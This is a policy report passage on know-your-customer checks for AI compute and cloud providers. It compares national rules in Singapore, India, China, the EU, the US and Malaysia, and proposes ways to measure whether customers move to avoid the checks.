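In February 2025 Singapore used general criminal law to charge three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. This approach lets a country punish false answers about end users without a KYC law, but only if suppliers ask who the end users are.

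### No equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force

No international body appears to have adopted a common standard for checking compute customers. The Group of Seven, which created the Financial Action Task Force for banks, agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, but the code covers organisations that develop AI systems rather than compute providers. National rules would be hard to combine because they require different information from different companies.

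| Rule | Who supplies the information | Main information | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2022 directions | Cloud providers and data centres | Customer's identity, purpose and ownership | None |
| China's 2022 fraud law | The customer, to the provider | Customer's real identity | None |
| EU AI Act | The model's developer | The model and its training compute | 10^25 operations |
| US rule of November 2026 | The data centre, to its chip supplier | Who owns or controls its customers | 12 million TPP |
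| Malaysia's planned law | Data centres | Operators, controlled chips and electricity use | None announced |

The history of banking gives some support to Egan and Heim's plan for the United States to start alone, since American banks had legal reporting duties 17 years before the Financial Action Task Force existed. But the Task Force's members broadly agreed on what they were trying to stop. The United States now mainly wants to keep Chinese companies from using its chips. China belongs to the Task Force, but it could not be part of a standard built around that goal, even though it has many of the developers and chips that a frontier safety scheme would need to cover.

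Because the United States controls the supply of chips, similar customer checks may spread quickly to many countries, even without a treaty or local laws. But these checks will be for Chinese ownership. Governments that adopt them to keep receiving chips have little reason to ask what an American or Malaysian customer is training.

### How to tell whether customers are moving

The early evidence from Malaysia is about investors' expectations and does not show that any customer has left because of an identity check. Shares in YTL Power, whose data centre arm is an Nvidia partner, fell by an eighth in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out the company's exposure to Megaspeed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) quotes analysts who expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links.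 One analyst also thought cloud companies might buy chips from more suppliers.

American cloud companies predicted that customers would leave because they disliked the checks. Evidence for this would include a German company that would pass an American check but chooses a European provider to avoid the paperwork. Customers who leave because a provider refuses them are not evidence for it. If a Chinese company leaves Johor in February 2027 because its data centre has no licence, the rule has excluded it, though it may move to a data centre in another country.

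The best test of whether checks drive customers away would compare large customers' bookings before and after a check begins with bookings over the same period in similar countries without one. It would also have to record where customers went, because allied governments could work together to address moves to other providers with American chips, but not moves to Chinese chips. Rental prices could also help, because if customers are moving to places without checks, the same chip should become more expensive to rent there than in countries with them.

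Someone would have to start collecting these figures before customers react. The US licensing deadline is in February 2027, and in late November Malaysia still did not know how many Chinese customers its data centres had.
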